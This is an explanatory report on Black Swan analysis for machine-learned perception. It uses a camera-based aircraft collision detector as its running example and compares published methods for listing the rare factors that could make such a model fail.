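# Black Swan analysis in machine-learning safety engineering: identifying rare, high-impact factors that could defeat a perception model

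## What Black Swan analysis is and why learned perception needs it

Black Swan analysis is the part of a safety analysis in which engineers use their judgement to identify rare conditions that could make a machine-learned component fail badly. The name comes from the essayist Nassim Taleb, who used it for surprising events with extreme consequences. The analysis has no single standard procedure, and teams use the term somewhat differently. This report covers its use on perception models, which are machine-learned components that turn sensor data, such as camera images, into descriptions of the scene.

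### A camera that has to find other aircraft

Large aircraft carry collision avoidance equipment that interrogates the radio transponders of nearby aircraft. Gliders and ultralights may have no transponder, as Katz, Moss and colleagues point out in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025), so another sensor, such as a camera, has to detect them.

*CoDANN II*, a 2021 report by the European aviation regulator EASA and the company Daedalean, examines such a system. A camera on the nose of the aircraft takes 12-megapixel images. Ordinary software cuts each image into tiles of 512 by 512 pixels and passes them to a neural network. For each tile, the network outputs a set of rectangles, each of which should enclose one flying object, with a category (fixed-wing, rotorcraft or drone) and a confidence value between 0 and 1. Ordinary software then joins the rectangles from successive images into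 tracks, which go to the pilot or, in a more ambitious version, directly to a flight computer. Daedalean has developed a camera-based traffic detector of this kind, PilotEye. When the pilots' association AOPA reported on it, PilotEye was undergoing certification with the American and European regulators at the same time, but neither had yet approved it.

The neural network is the perception model in this system. It can report an aircraft where there is none, which distracts the pilot and, if it happens often, reduces the pilot's trust. A false negative, where the model fails to detect an object that is present, is more serious.

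The detector's operational design domain, or ODD, is the set of conditions in which it is designed to work. EASA's version covers visual flight in daytime, from one hour after sunrise to one hour before sunset, at least 300 feet above the ground, with the aircraft's nose no more than 30 degrees up or down. A clock and an altimeter can check some of these limits. Visibility is harder to check, and using a second learned model to check it introduces that model's errors. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) lists defining a learned component's ODD, and tracing it through to the network, among the key remaining challenges.

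Engineers train the network to recognise aircraft from labelled examples instead of programming it to do so. *AVOIDDS* (Smyers, Katz and colleagues, 2023) provides a public set of 72,000 such images, generated with a flight simulator. The images are spread evenly over six kinds of cloud cover, three aircraft types and four regions of the United States, with times of day drawn at random between 08:00 and 17:00, but all are set on 1 January. On that date the sun never rises more than about 30 degrees above the horizon in any of the four regions, so the set has no images lit by a high summer sun, although a July noon falls well inside the ODD of any daytime system. An image taken then would be an out-of-distribution input, meaning an input unlike the data on which the model was trained. The model might handle it well, but its training gives no particular reason to expect that.

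### Why nobody can derive the boundary cases

In conventional avionics, engineers can work out the edge cases from the requirements. If a rule requires at least 400 feet of vertical separation between two aircraft at their closest approach, a tester knows to try 399 and 401 feet.

A learned detector has no written specification of what an aircraft looks like. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023) notes that the parameters of such a model are neither hand-coded nor derived from physics. A training procedure adjusts them until the outputs fit the examples. One tile of the camera image holds 786,432 colour values, and nobody can write down which combinations of them amount to "aircraft". The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) makes the same point about cars: it is not clear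 how one would specify that there is a car in an image. In effect, the data serve as the specification, which is always incomplete because no one can collect every possible input. Between the examples, engineers have to assume a kind of smoothness, so that an input between two training images gets a response between theirs.

This complicates certification as well as testing. *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI Based Applications* (2025) calls the established framework, which starts from requirements, unsuitable for components whose development starts from data. In *Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?*, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich (2025) adds that engineers can still recognise bad behaviour, even without an explicit statement of correct behaviour. If a detector draws no rectangle around an aircraft in plain view, it has failed, whether or not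 anyone can define an aircraft in pixels. But engineers can't look up where to search for such failures in a document, so they need expert judgement to decide.

### What an average hides

Good overall test results do not make the search unnecessary. Smyers and colleagues trained a standard detector on 64,800 of their images and tested it on the other 7,200. Its recall, the share of aircraft present that it found, was 0.907 overall. Recall was 0.988 for the Boeing 737 but 0.844 for the much smaller Cessna Skyhawk, and it fell to 0.818 for aircraft more than 500 metres away. The training set held equal numbers of each aircraft type, so the Cessna's lower recall is not due to a scarcity of examples and probably reflects its size.

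Those are common conditions, with hundreds or thousands of test images each. For rare ones the arithmetic is much worse. Overall recall is a weighted sum,

R = w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + … + wₙRₙ,

where Rₖ is the recall in condition k and wₖ is the share of the test aircraft that appear in it. Take an invented condition that makes up one test image in a thousand, and suppose the model misses every aircraft in it. Overall recall drops from 0.907 to 0.906. Among 7,200 test images about seven would show the condition, and if the simulator never rendered it, none would. The weights also come from the designers' even spread over cloud types and regions, and the sky keeps no such proportions.

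Training tends to push errors towards rare cases. According to the National Academies, statistical learning achieves low overall error partly by accepting worse performance on uncommon cases in exchange for better performance on common ones. The guarantees of learning theory do not help because they hold only for inputs drawn from the same distribution as the training data, as Dietterich notes. If the inputs in real operation come mostly from a region that the training data covered poorly, the error can be arbitrarily large.

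In a small demonstration, Smyers and colleagues trained a second detector only on images taken around Palo Alto, in fair weather, before 15:00. Around Palo Alto, 98.4 per cent of its detections were real aircraft, compared with 81.9 per cent around Boston. Surprisingly, its recall held up in the new places, so the problem was more false alarms rather than more missed aircraft. It is therefore risky to assume which way a model will fail. Both detectors also did worse under a clear sky, a familiar condition, than under most kinds of cloud. The researchers had not expected this and could only suggest possible explanations, such as an aircraft blending into sharply visible terrain.

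A team also cannot wait for accident data to accumulate. Katz and colleagues estimate that jet transports now have roughly one mid-air collision per 650 million flight hours, so no fleet of test aircraft will encounter enough collisions to learn from.

### Surprising to whom?

In his 2007 book *The Black Swan*, Taleb defines a black swan as an event that meets three criteria. It is an outlier, because nothing in the past convincingly points to its possibility. It has an extreme impact. After it happens, people find explanations that make it look predictable. Taleb applies these criteria strictly. *The black swan paradox* (Vermeulen, 2025) recounts that he refused to call the Covid-19 pandemic a black swan, though many others had.

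In a footnote to the prologue Taleb also denies that there is any "objective Black Swan", the same for every observer. The attacks of 11 September 2001 were one for the victims and not for the people who planned them. The risk researcher Terje Aven (2015), in *Implications of black swans to the foundations and practice of risk assessment*, builds the definition on this point: a black swan is a surprising extreme event relative to someone's knowledge or beliefs. Aven divides such events into three types. Some were unknown to everybody. Some were known to other people but not to those who did the analysis. Others the analysts knew about and had judged so improbable that they did not believe they would happen. (One later proposal, *A Black Swan Hypothesis*, goes further and traces a whole class of black swans to human misperception of value and likelihood.)

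The Norwegian Oil and Gas Association's *Black Swans* (2017), to which Aven was a main contributor, gives examples of each type. The September 2001 attacks were an event known to others. The Fukushima accident of 2011 was known and dismissed, because a tsunami of that size had happened before but people judged the probability too small to act on. The association suggests a new kind of virus as an example of an event unknown to everybody.

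The types of Black Swan look different when a perception model is at risk, and experts can uncover some much more fully than others.

Deliberately altered images are a past example of a danger unknown to everybody. Engineers now know that tiny changes to an image, or stickers on a real object, can fool a vision model. Researchers first described the effect in deep neural networks in 2013, so a team listing the dangers to its network in 2010 could hardly have included it. Listing dangers is nearly useless against events of this type. It helps to build margin into the rest of the system with a second sensor, monitoring in service, and a safe response to unexplained behaviour.

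An invented case illustrates an event that is unknown to the engineers but known to others. Glider pilots know that several gliders sometimes circle together in rising air, but a machine-learning engineer may not. From a distance, the gliders' outlines overlap. EASA mentions that the detector's software may merge overlapping rectangles, because two rectangles in one place usually mark the same object. Here, the merging could combine two gliders into one track and lose one of them. A glider pilot taking part in the analysis might quickly raise this problem, which the engineers might never think of on their own.

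The last type requires engineers to re-examine the assumptions behind an existing risk rating, rather than discover a new factor. In another invented example, a team considers an insect smeared on the camera's window. The smear covers a thousandth of the picture, and aircraft drift across the picture, so the team assumes the smear would hide any one of them for a moment at most and rates the risk as negligible. That assumption holds for nearly all traffic, but it fails for an aircraft on a collision course. Two aircraft flying straight towards a collision keep a constant bearing to each other, so the intruder stays at one spot in the image as it grows, and the smear could hide it for much longer than a moment.

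### The objection from the definition

If a black swan is by nature unforeseeable, then nothing experts can list in advance is a black swan. This is consistent with Taleb's advice that people should adjust to the existence of black swans "rather than naïvely try to predict them". Haugen and Vinnem (2015) raise this objection against Aven in particular in *Perspectives on risk and the unforeseen*. They would restrict the term to events unknown to everybody, and they consider the wider definition counterproductive in managing risk.

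The risk analyst Elisabeth Paté-Cornell argues that people in government and industry use "black swan" too freely after a disaster, as an excuse for poor planning, according to an editorial by AIChE, the American chemical engineers' institute. She reserves the term for events that nobody could have imagined because nothing like them had happened, and calls combinations of known forces "perfect storms".

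Aven's side shares the worry but draws the opposite conclusion. The Norwegian Oil and Gas Association grants that calling an event unthinkable can be used to justify doing nothing. It finds this unacceptable because other people may already know about the event, or someone may learn about it later. On this view, analysts can identify the second and third of Aven's types if they ask the right people and re-examine their own assumptions.

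This reply seems good enough for finding dangers to a perception model, but once a team has listed an event and taken it seriously, the event can no longer surprise that team and, by Aven's own definition, stops being a black swan for them. The exercise therefore produces candidate black swans, which are named factors that are rare or get little attention but that experts flag as able to cause a severe failure. A factor is anything in the system or its surroundings that can change how well the perception model performs. The exercise cannot identify Haugen and Vinnem's events, and a finished list is no evidence that there are few of them. The Norwegian association thinks they are relatively unlikely in the petroleum industry, where experience is long and knowledge strong, but learned perception in aircraft has no such record.

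Aven uses "unknown unknown" only for what is unknown to everybody. Engineers often use it for any factor that nobody involved in the analysis has thought of, even if an outsider could have told them about it. The term has this wider sense from here on.

### Where the analysis sits

Car makers have a framework for this kind of problem in ISO 21448, a 2022 international standard for road vehicles. It covers hazards that arise even though nothing has broken. For example, the camera and the network can both work correctly, and the system can still miss an aircraft because the sun is behind it. The sun's position is then a triggering condition, the standard's term for a condition in a scenario that sets off hazardous behaviour in a system with no fault.

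The standard sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know of them.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1 | Area 2 |
| Unknown | Area 4 | Area 3 |

Developers shrink area 2 by changing the design or narrowing the conditions of use. They can shrink area 3 only by finding the scenarios in it, which moves those scenarios into area 2, where they can work on them. They continue until they can argue that the risk left in both areas is acceptable. The circling gliders start in area 3 and move to area 2 once the team talks to a glider pilot. The smeared window is harder to place. It belongs to area 2 on paper because the team knows of it, but the team has argued the risk away and nobody is working on it. A Black Swan analysis has to look for unknown scenarios and also for known ones that the team has dismissed.

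Black Swan analysis belongs early in the safety process. In Dietterich's outline of traditional safety engineering, engineers first define the system's scope and operational domain, then break that domain into scenarios and assess what could go wrong in each, how likely it is and how severe. Mitigations, safety requirements, design, testing and monitoring in service come after. Black Swan analysis adds to the hazard analysis and risk assessment steps, and it needs a stated operational domain to work from. For a learned component, it is best done before the training data are complete, because the data are the nearest thing to a specification and engineers can still request more images to cover the factors they find. The analysis also has to be repeated because, according to the National Academies, many of the places where such systems will work are open worlds, in which new kinds of object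 appear even inside the operational domain.

Engineers begin by listing the factors that could defeat the model, starting from the ODD and from what each part of the system depends on. These factors can go well beyond a dataset's own categories. For aircraft detection, Al-Shareefy, Butler and Hoang (2024), in *An AIC-based approach for articulating unpredictable problems in open complex environments*, added the position of the sun relative to the camera, among other factors. The team then looks for scenarios the list does not suggest, for example by altering ones it already knows. Next it rates each factor on how much it currently worries the team and on how good the knowledge behind that rating is. Without the second score, the smeared window would have stayed at the bottom of the list. The team records the ratings, its reasons and the action it has decided on in a table called the factor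 register. Finally, it tests the list against data, in simulation or on recorded flights, because some factors that worry everyone will turn out not to harm the model, while a seemingly harmless condition, such as a clear sky, may do so.

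## Listing the factors that could defeat the model

Most engineers could quickly name cloud, darkness and distance as things that stop a camera from detecting an aircraft. Finding less obvious factors takes a method. The published methods differ mainly in whether engineers start from an accident, the path of light into the camera, the errors in the model's output, or the way developers build and test the model.

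### Eight steps from a collision to a list

Al-Shareefy and colleagues at the University of Southampton start from the accident. In each of their eight steps, an engineer, whom they call the "architect", answers a set question with the help of a prompt, using the answers to all the earlier steps as input. The architect words each answer as a claim beginning "The architect asserts that". The format imitates chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a language model to write out its reasoning in stages, but here a person does the reasoning.

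The questions draw on Appreciation, Influence, Control (AIC), a framework by W. E. Smith that sorts the factors that matter to a system by how much power the system has over them. The system controls some factors directly. It can only influence others, because someone else controls them. It has to "appreciate" the rest, which means taking them into account without being able to change them.

Step 1 is to identify, from a brief description of the problem, which unsafe interactions could occur. The researchers identified unplanned contact in flight between two or more aircraft, one of them equipped with camera-based collision avoidance. In step 2, the architect lists the systems that contribute to this interaction, which here are the collision avoidance system, the aircraft that carries it, and the other aircraft, called the intruder. While considering the intruder's movement, the researchers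 noticed an unwritten assumption that it is in constant motion, so they returned to step 1 and added it. Now that the assumption is written down, someone can challenge it, for example by pointing out that it excludes a hovering helicopter.

Step 3 is to identify what each of those systems does that makes the encounter unsafe. For the collision avoidance system, the researchers asserted that the only potential unsafe action is the perception model's failure to detect the intruder. This claim is too strong, because a late detection can be as bad as none, and a false alarm can lead the pilot to make a needless manoeuvre.

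In step 4, the architect converts the failure into a purpose by imagining a skill that would prevent it. The purpose must hold in every scenario because the architect derives the next three answers from it. The researchers first chose detecting intruder aircraft reliably and correctly, and asserted that no other primary purpose was possible.

In step 5, the architect asks what the system must influence to achieve its purpose. The researchers found that defining the purpose as detection confined their thinking too much, so they returned to step 4 and broadened the purpose to helping the pilot judge whether the surrounding airspace is safe. Their answer to step 5 was then the pilot's decision-making, which the system influences by making the pilot more aware of nearby traffic. In step 6, the architect asks what the system must control directly to have that influence. The researchers' answer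 was a prediction model that forecasts the intruder's next positions and estimates the risk of collision.

At step 7, the architect looks for factors that affect the success of those control actions but that the system cannot control. The researchers named the limits of the camera's images, the range of attitudes (pitch, roll and yaw) in which an intruder may appear, and the position of the sun relative to the camera.

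In step 8 the architect collects every factor named in the earlier answers, defines it and counts its mentions. The total was 104. The pilot's decision-making process had the most mentions, at 11, and the researchers called it the most critical factor, though they also regard rarely mentioned factors as possible sources of surprise. The change of purpose in step 4 probably contributed a good deal to this ranking, because the pilot would have come up less often if the researchers had kept detection as the purpose.

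### What the 104 factors amount to

Al-Shareefy and colleagues compared their result with the public image set of Smyers and colleagues, which they took to cover four kinds of factor: weather, aircraft type, time of day and region. Beyond those four, the eight steps had identified the sun's position relative to the camera, birds, drones, intruding military aircraft, fog, humidity, turbulence in cloud, and the shapes and sizes of raindrops. They had also identified the intruder's distance and attitude, and the attitude of the camera's own aircraft.

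The gain is smaller than the increase from four factors to 104 suggests. Smyers and colleagues had already varied the distance to the intruder, the headings of both aircraft, and the pitch and roll of the camera's aircraft, so several of the "additional" factors were already in the images. Birds, drones, fog, rain and the intruder's own pitch and roll seem to be new. The sun's position in the sky varied with the time and region, but nobody set its angle to the camera, so an analyst comparing glare with no glare would have to calculate that angle from the time, place and heading of each image.

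The two numbers are also counts of different things. In step 8 the architect collects every tagged item in the analysis. These include two that aren't conditions anyone could photograph: the collision prediction model, which is part of the design, and the risk of a collision, which the design calculates.

A team that wants to protect the perception model therefore has to sort the list. About twenty of the 104 factors appear in the paper itself, and they fall roughly into three groups.

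- Some change what reaches the camera or how an aircraft looks in the image. The sun's position, fog, rain, birds, drones, distance and attitude belong here.
- The pilot's awareness and decision-making matter only after the model has produced its output. No improvement to the network will fix a pilot who misreads a correct warning, and testing for that takes pilots in a simulator, not more images.
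- Others belong to the wider system, such as an attacker who delays the warning, or an aircraft that accelerates harder than the design allows for.

Some factors are hard to classify. An attacker might also change the detection threshold, the confidence value below which the software discards a detection. Al-Shareefy and colleagues first give this as an example of a factor that affects perception, then list it among those not directly related to missed or false detections. They also put the effect of wind on the camera in the second group, although a shaking camera produces blurred images. It seems safer to keep a doubtful factor on the perception list, since that adds only one more test.

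The evidence that the method works is thin. The researchers applied it to one case and judged for themselves that it had improved their foresight. Each step ends when the architect is satisfied that nothing is missing, and an architect with a blind spot will be satisfied too early. The comparison was also an easy one, because Smyers and colleagues were choosing settings for a flight simulator, not trying to list everything that could go wrong. A fairer test would give several teams the same brief, with some using the eight steps and others using an established technique or plain brainstorming, and then compare their lists. In an earlier paper on a related method, *AIC approach for intelligent systems requirements elicitation* (2024), the Southampton group left that kind of comparison to future work, and the eight-step paper does not include one either.

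### Guide words and the path of the light

Chemical engineers have an older method for making themselves imagine what could go wrong, called a hazard and operability study, or HAZOP. They go through a plant pipe by pipe and combine each property, such as flow or pressure, with a fixed set of guide words, such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse". For each combination, they ask what it could mean and what would happen as a result.

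Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues, in *CV-HAZOP* (2015), did the same for computer vision. In place of a pipe they followed information, which light carries from a scene to a camera and which the camera passes on as data. They divided this path into seven locations: the light sources, the medium (air, for instance), the single object, groups of objects, the camera's optics, its electronics, and the algorithm. Each location has its own parameters, 52 in all. The medium, for example, has transparency, colour spectrum, texture, wave properties and the particles in it. They used 17 guide words, including some for space and time such as "in front of" and "faster", so there were

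52 × 17 = 884

combinations to consider. Several people worked through each location separately and then compared notes. Some combinations made no sense and others had several meanings, and the final list held 947 entries. The work took nine experts a year, according to Zendel, Murschitz and Humenberger. The list has since grown to over 1,000 entries, as Zendel (2023) reports in *Test Data for Dependable Computer Vision Applications*.

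The entries are general, so a team has to adapt them to its own system. The last column gives invented examples of this for the aircraft detector. The other columns come from the public *CV-HAZOP Checklist*.

| Location and parameter | Guide word | Meaning in the checklist | For the aircraft detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light source, position | In front of | The source is in the camera's view and overexposes part of the image | A low sun close to the intruder |
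| Light source, number | As well as | Mirrors create apparent extra sources | The sun glinting off a lake below |
| Light source, position | Where else | The light is not where expected, and an algorithm trained on old scenes detects less | A high July sun, after training on January images |
| Medium, transparency | More | The air is clearer than expected, with more contrast | Sharp terrain behind the intruder |
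| Medium, particles | More | Large particles look like separate objects | Hail, or insects close to the lens |

The third row is the summer sun missing from the simulated image set, and the fourth is the clear sky whose effect surprised Smyers and colleagues. People looking for dangers tend to think of fog rather than unusually clear air. An engineer who had gone through the checklist would at least have had to consider both, because the guide word "more" applies to transparency just as "less" does.

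The grid also lets a team stop when they have considered every combination, rather than when they feel they have done enough. They may still have overlooked a second or third meaning of a combination, and a few entries in the checklist read "MISSING".

Zendel and colleagues tested their list against data, and nobody has reported a similar test for the eight steps. The task they chose was stereo vision, in which an algorithm estimates depth by matching points between two images. Six experts went through the 947 entries and found 289 relevant to the task, 552 not applicable, and 106 that they could not judge from the existing images. They then searched three standard datasets for the 289 relevant entries. KITTI, a set of street scenes, had the best coverage, with 76 of them, about a quarter. All three datasets largely lacked effects of the medium, the sensor and interacting light sources.

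Next, the evaluators outlined the areas of the images where a listed hazard appeared, and the researchers ran six stereo algorithms. For every algorithm on every dataset, the error rate inside the outlines was 1.05 to 2.23 times the rate over the whole image. Randomly placed boxes of the same size had about the same error rate as the whole image, so the small size of the outlined areas does not explain the result. *Analyzing Computer Vision Data* (Zendel and colleagues, 2017), a later study with nine algorithms, also found that images containing listed hazards tended to be the difficult ones.

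This is reasonable evidence that the entries describe real difficulties. It is weaker support for using the list on a neural network, because the six algorithms in the first test matched images by hand-written rules. It also cannot show that the list is complete, because the experts could only outline hazards that were already on it. The list cannot include the aircraft's pilot, for example, because the path of information in this analysis ends at the algorithm.

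### Starting from the model's mistakes

In *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems' Perception Capabilities*, Molloy and McDermid (2022) apply guide words to the model's description of the scene, which the rest of the system has to treat as true, rather than to the incoming light. "No" means that the model fails to identify a relevant object, "as well as" means that it reports an object that is not there, and "other than" means that it classifies an object wrongly. "Early" and "late" refer to the moment of detection. They dropped "before" and "after" as irrelevant and added "intermittent", for an object that the model identifies in some images and not in others, or whose classification keeps changing.

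They added it because of experience with real systems. In 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software had detected her but kept changing its classification, and with every change it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so at one point it predicted that she would move along the road rather than across it.

The aircraft detector could fail in a similar way when its software builds tracks. The network's confidence in a distant intruder may hover around the detection threshold, so that the rectangle appears in some images but not others. If the software drops the track whenever the rectangle disappears, it may never build up enough history to recognise a collision course, even if the network detects the intruder in half of the images. An engineer who starts with conditions in the sky and works inwards to the software could easily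 miss this failure, because nothing in the sky has changed.

Asking what "late" would mean leads a team to another factor, the distribution of distances in the training and test data. In the simulated encounters of Smyers and colleagues, two aircraft approach nearly head-on at 60 to 70 metres per second each, closing the distance between them by roughly 130 metres every second. When they are 500 metres apart, less than four seconds remain. More than three fifths of the images in the dataset show the intruder closer than 500 metres. A network could find every aircraft in those images and still give the pilot hardly any time to react in a head-on encounter at such speeds.

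Molloy and McDermid analyse one scenario at a time and record the results in a table. For each deviation, the analysts write down the hazard, the situation, the consequences, the credible causes, and a safety requirement that would prevent the cause or reduce the effect. The factors that could defeat the model go in the causes column, where the method helps least. An engineer using the word "no" knows to consider a missed aircraft, but still has to think of the sun as a cause or find it in a checklist like the one by Zendel and colleagues. Such a checklist complements the method by listing physical conditions that might produce the errors it identifies.

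Not every deviation is dangerous. In one of Molloy and McDermid's examples, a system for detecting the painted centre lines of runways and taxiways also picked up the joins in the concrete. Whether that matters depends on what the aircraft does with the extra lines. Molloy and McDermid leave out common-mode failures, in which one cause defeats several safeguards together. This is a serious omission for the aircraft detector, because low sun can dazzle the pilot and the camera at the same moment. The pilot is meant to catch the camera's misses, but is then likely to miss the same aircraft.

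### Weaknesses that arise before the flight

Some factors that can defeat a perception model are already present when the aircraft takes off. *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving* (Czarnecki and Salay, 2019) names seven sources of uncertainty in a learned model's output. Three overlap with the lists above: how much of the object is visible in the scene, the properties of the sensor, and differences between operation and training, such as a camera that has slipped out of alignment. The other four come from development: the definition of what the model should detect, the range of situations in the training and test data, the labels, and what the model has learned.

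The definition of what the detector should report is easy to overlook. A hot-air balloon, for example, fits none of the three categories in EASA's example detector. If nobody has decided whether the detector should report balloons, one developer may collect pictures of them while another discards them, and one labeller may mark a balloon that another leaves unmarked. Each unmarked balloon in the training data pushes the network towards treating balloons as background. Czarnecki and Salay suggest finding such problems by measuring how often labellers disagree. A team using recorded flights could have several people label the same images, then examine the ones they label differently.

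Simulated images avoid the disagreement but can introduce another error. Smyers and colleagues generated the labels from the simulator's position data. Such a label can enclose an aircraft that is completely hidden by cloud. Unless someone filters out those images, the network is penalized for missing an aircraft that no camera could detect.

*Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024), written by engineers at Bosch, gives a longer list, with fourteen "safety concerns" in four categories. Each concern is a source of weakness in a neural network.

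| Category | Safety concerns |
|---|---|
| Open world | ODD too complex to specify fully; data that do not cover it; change over time |
| Data | Leakage between training and test data; poor labels; bias; mismatch between the data and the place of use |
| Network | Side effects of design choices; unreliable confidence values; brittleness; incomprehensibility |
| Evaluation | Gaps between what developers intend, specify and build; metrics that ignore safety; unknown behaviour in rare cases |

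These concerns differ from triggering conditions. In the scheme that Abrecht and colleagues take from ISO 21448, a triggering condition activates a weakness in the model, the weakness leads to a wrong output, and the wrong output may lead to dangerous behaviour. For the aircraft detector, the low sun is the triggering condition, too few training images with glare are the safety concern, and the missing rectangle is the wrong output. A team that lists only the low sun knows what to test, but it must also identify the safety concern to know what to repair. The same missing rectangle could come from another cause, such as bad labels, which more images of glare would not fix.

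Leakage between training and test data is a concern that thinking about weather will not reveal. Successive images from one flight are almost identical, so if a developer splits recorded images at random, near-copies of the training images end up in the test set. The detector then appears to handle new situations even though it was tested on familiar ones. Standard recall can also mislead, because it gives an aircraft flying away the same weight as one on a collision course, so a model can improve its score without becoming any safer.

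The product may stay in service for decades, during which the camera's sensor will age and the traffic will change. A factor list that was adequate at certification can therefore become inadequate even if no one made a mistake.

Neither paper offers much evidence that its list is complete or that using it improves a system. Czarnecki and Salay call theirs a position paper and a first step, and they think only extensive testing and data collection in the field can reveal unknown unknowns. An earlier version of the Bosch list had nine concerns, and Abrecht and colleagues expanded it after feedback from other engineers. They think it is impossible to anticipate every rare case, especially those that exist only as patterns of pixels. This limit affects every method here. Experts can list "low sun" because there is a word for it, but a combination of colour values that makes the network miss an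 aircraft may correspond to nothing anyone would think to name. Abrecht and colleagues add that a rare case is not necessarily a difficult one.

### One balloon, five starting points

An invented case shows how the sources differ. Ninety minutes before sunset, which is inside the detector's ODD, a hot-air balloon drifts just below the sun as seen from the camera. An engineer might write down the following from each source.

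| Source | What the engineer might note |
|---|---|
| Al-Shareefy and colleagues | The sun is close to the camera's line of sight, and a pilot who sees nothing in the glare may distrust a correct warning |
| Zendel and colleagues | Overexposure swallows part of the balloon's outline, and reflections inside the lens add false shapes |
| Molloy and McDermid | The detector reports the balloon late, or on and off, or as a rotorcraft |
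| Czarnecki and Salay | Nobody defined whether a balloon counts, so labellers may have left balloons unmarked |
| Abrecht and colleagues | The few balloon pictures may all come from one event, with near-copies in the test set |

Each note leads to different work. The first calls for trials with pilots, the second for test images with glare, and the third for a requirement on how early a detection must come. The fourth means rechecking the labels, and the fifth means re-splitting the data by event. A team that used only one source would probably do only one of these tasks and assume it had dealt with the balloon.

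If time is short, the guide-word checklist looks like the best place to start. The year of work needed to build it is already done, and filtering it for one detector takes far less work. It is also the only one of the five whose entries are supported by measurements. However, it covers only the path of the light, so a team would still need to go through the labels, the data split and the timing of detections separately. The eight steps add most where a person has to act on the output, as the pilot does here.

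All five mostly produce factors one at a time, whereas the balloon is dangerous because several factors coincide. The 104 factors from the eight steps alone make 5,356 pairs and 182,104 sets of three, far too many for experts to discuss individually. *AIC-Based Unforeseen Emergent Scenarios (Black Swan Events) Discovery Method for Autonomous Systems* (2024) presents the Southampton group's separate method for finding whole scenarios.

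## Finding unforeseen scenarios by altering known ones

The separate Southampton method starts from an interaction that engineers already know about and changes how its two sides relate to each other. Al-Shareefy and colleagues illustrate the kind of surprise they are looking for with an incident from 2022. A food delivery robot rolled through a crime scene in Los Angeles, where it could have destroyed evidence, after a cameraman lifted the police tape for it. People and barriers would appear on any list of factors for a delivery robot, but the designers probably hadn't considered that a bystander might help the robot go somewhere it should not be.

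### Four ways to alter an interaction

The engineer first breaks a requirement down into single interactions, each with a source, an action and a "sink" (the thing the source acts on). The engineer labels each interaction's type (control, influence or appreciation, as in the eight-step method) and its effect on the sink (supportive, obstructive or neutral). The engineer then changes one label, keeps the others, and looks for circumstances in which the altered statement would be true. Al-Shareefy and colleagues give examples for a system that warns a pilot of possible collisions.

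| What changes | Known interaction | Altered interaction | Resulting scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type | The system influences the pilot | The system controls the pilot | Under stress, the pilot obeys every warning without judging it |
| Direction | The weather affects the system | The aircraft affects the weather | A bug or cyber attack alters the environmental data that the system receives |
| Effect | The system helps the pilot | The system does nothing | It enters a diagnostic mode in flight and stops giving warnings |
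| All of these | The system influences the pilot | The pilot controls the system | The pilot changes its sensitivity, or an attacker does so through the pilot's access |

The altered statement often seems absurd at first, and the engineer has to find a sense in which it could be true. In the weather example, the researchers settled on corrupted data. They don't give a more literal answer, which is that aircraft leave condensation trails that might interfere with a camera's detection of small objects against the sky. Two engineers could easily get different scenarios from the same shift, so the method's results depend heavily on who uses it.

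### The drone and the laser

The researchers' main example is Eagle Nest, a design for a security drone that patrols a railway line and uses a learned perception model to recognise hostile drones. An earlier analysis had suggested that local people might point lasers at the drone to disorient it. The designers therefore required the camera to turn away from any laser attack it detects and then return to its original position.

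Al-Shareefy and colleagues break this requirement down into five interactions and choose one, "the camera detects laser light". They label it appreciation because the camera can detect the laser but has no power over it. Then they change the type to control and ask how a camera could control a laser beam. They answer that it could reflect the beam if the lens had a reflective coating and the drone turned the lens to the right angle.

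This seems more like a design idea than a hazard, and the researchers themselves describe it as the system adapting to a threat. Asking where the reflected beam goes could reveal a hazard, since it might reach the eyes of a train driver, but they don't ask. They work through only this shift in full. They give one sentence to the reversed direction, in which the laser "detects" the camera, meaning that attackers learn from the drone's defences. This is very little support for their claim that the case study demonstrates the method's effectiveness.

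A further shift on the same interaction, invented here as an illustration, changes only the effect and produces a scenario a safety engineer could use.

| | Known interaction | Published shift | Illustrative shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action of the camera | Detects the laser | Reflects the laser | Detects the laser |
| Type | Appreciation | Control | Appreciation |
| Effect on the attack | Obstructive | Obstructive | Supportive |
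| Scenario | The camera turns away and avoids the glare | A coated lens sends the beam elsewhere | The attacker uses the camera's reaction to hide |

An attacker can exploit the drone's response to a laser even when nothing has broken and the perception model detects the laser correctly. Because the camera must turn away from the laser, anyone with a laser pointer can decide where the drone does not look. A second person standing next to the laser can then cross the track unseen. If the laser stays on, the camera turns away again each time it comes back.

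The engineer can then ask whether the same thing could happen without an attacker. It could if the model mistook another bright point for a laser, such as the headlamp of a train or low sun glinting off a rail. The drone would then turn its camera away from an approaching train. The team now has a triggering condition to test with images of headlamps and shiny rails, and a reason to limit how long the camera may look away.

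The illustration depended on the full requirement, because the phrase "the camera detects laser light" leaves out that the camera turns away. It would help to count an altered scenario only when the engineer can name the condition, the system's wrong response and the harm. The reflecting lens would not count until someone added the train driver.

Combining three types, two directions and three effects gives 18 versions of each interaction. Seventeen of these differ from the original, so the five interactions in this one requirement would give 85 altered statements to consider. The method asks for only four per interaction, but a full design has many requirements, and the researchers acknowledge that the number of scenarios may become a problem. Another limit is that the method alters one interaction at a time, so it has no step that would combine a balloon with a low sun.

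### Red teams and reversed assumptions

A red team is a group that attacks a plan or system so that its owners can find the weaknesses before an opponent does. Masys (2012), in *Black swans to grey swans*, argues that combining red teaming with scenario planning can challenge the mental models that lead people to overlook black swans. Masys draws on published cases from other fields and does not test the method.

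A red team told to cross the railway unseen would probably find the laser trick quickly, because its members have a goal and no attachment to the design. They would be less likely to think of the glinting rail, because it involves no attacker. Most dangers to an aircraft detector also arise without an attacker. A red team for the detector would therefore need an unusual task, such as using only ordinary weather and traffic to bring another aircraft dangerously close undetected.

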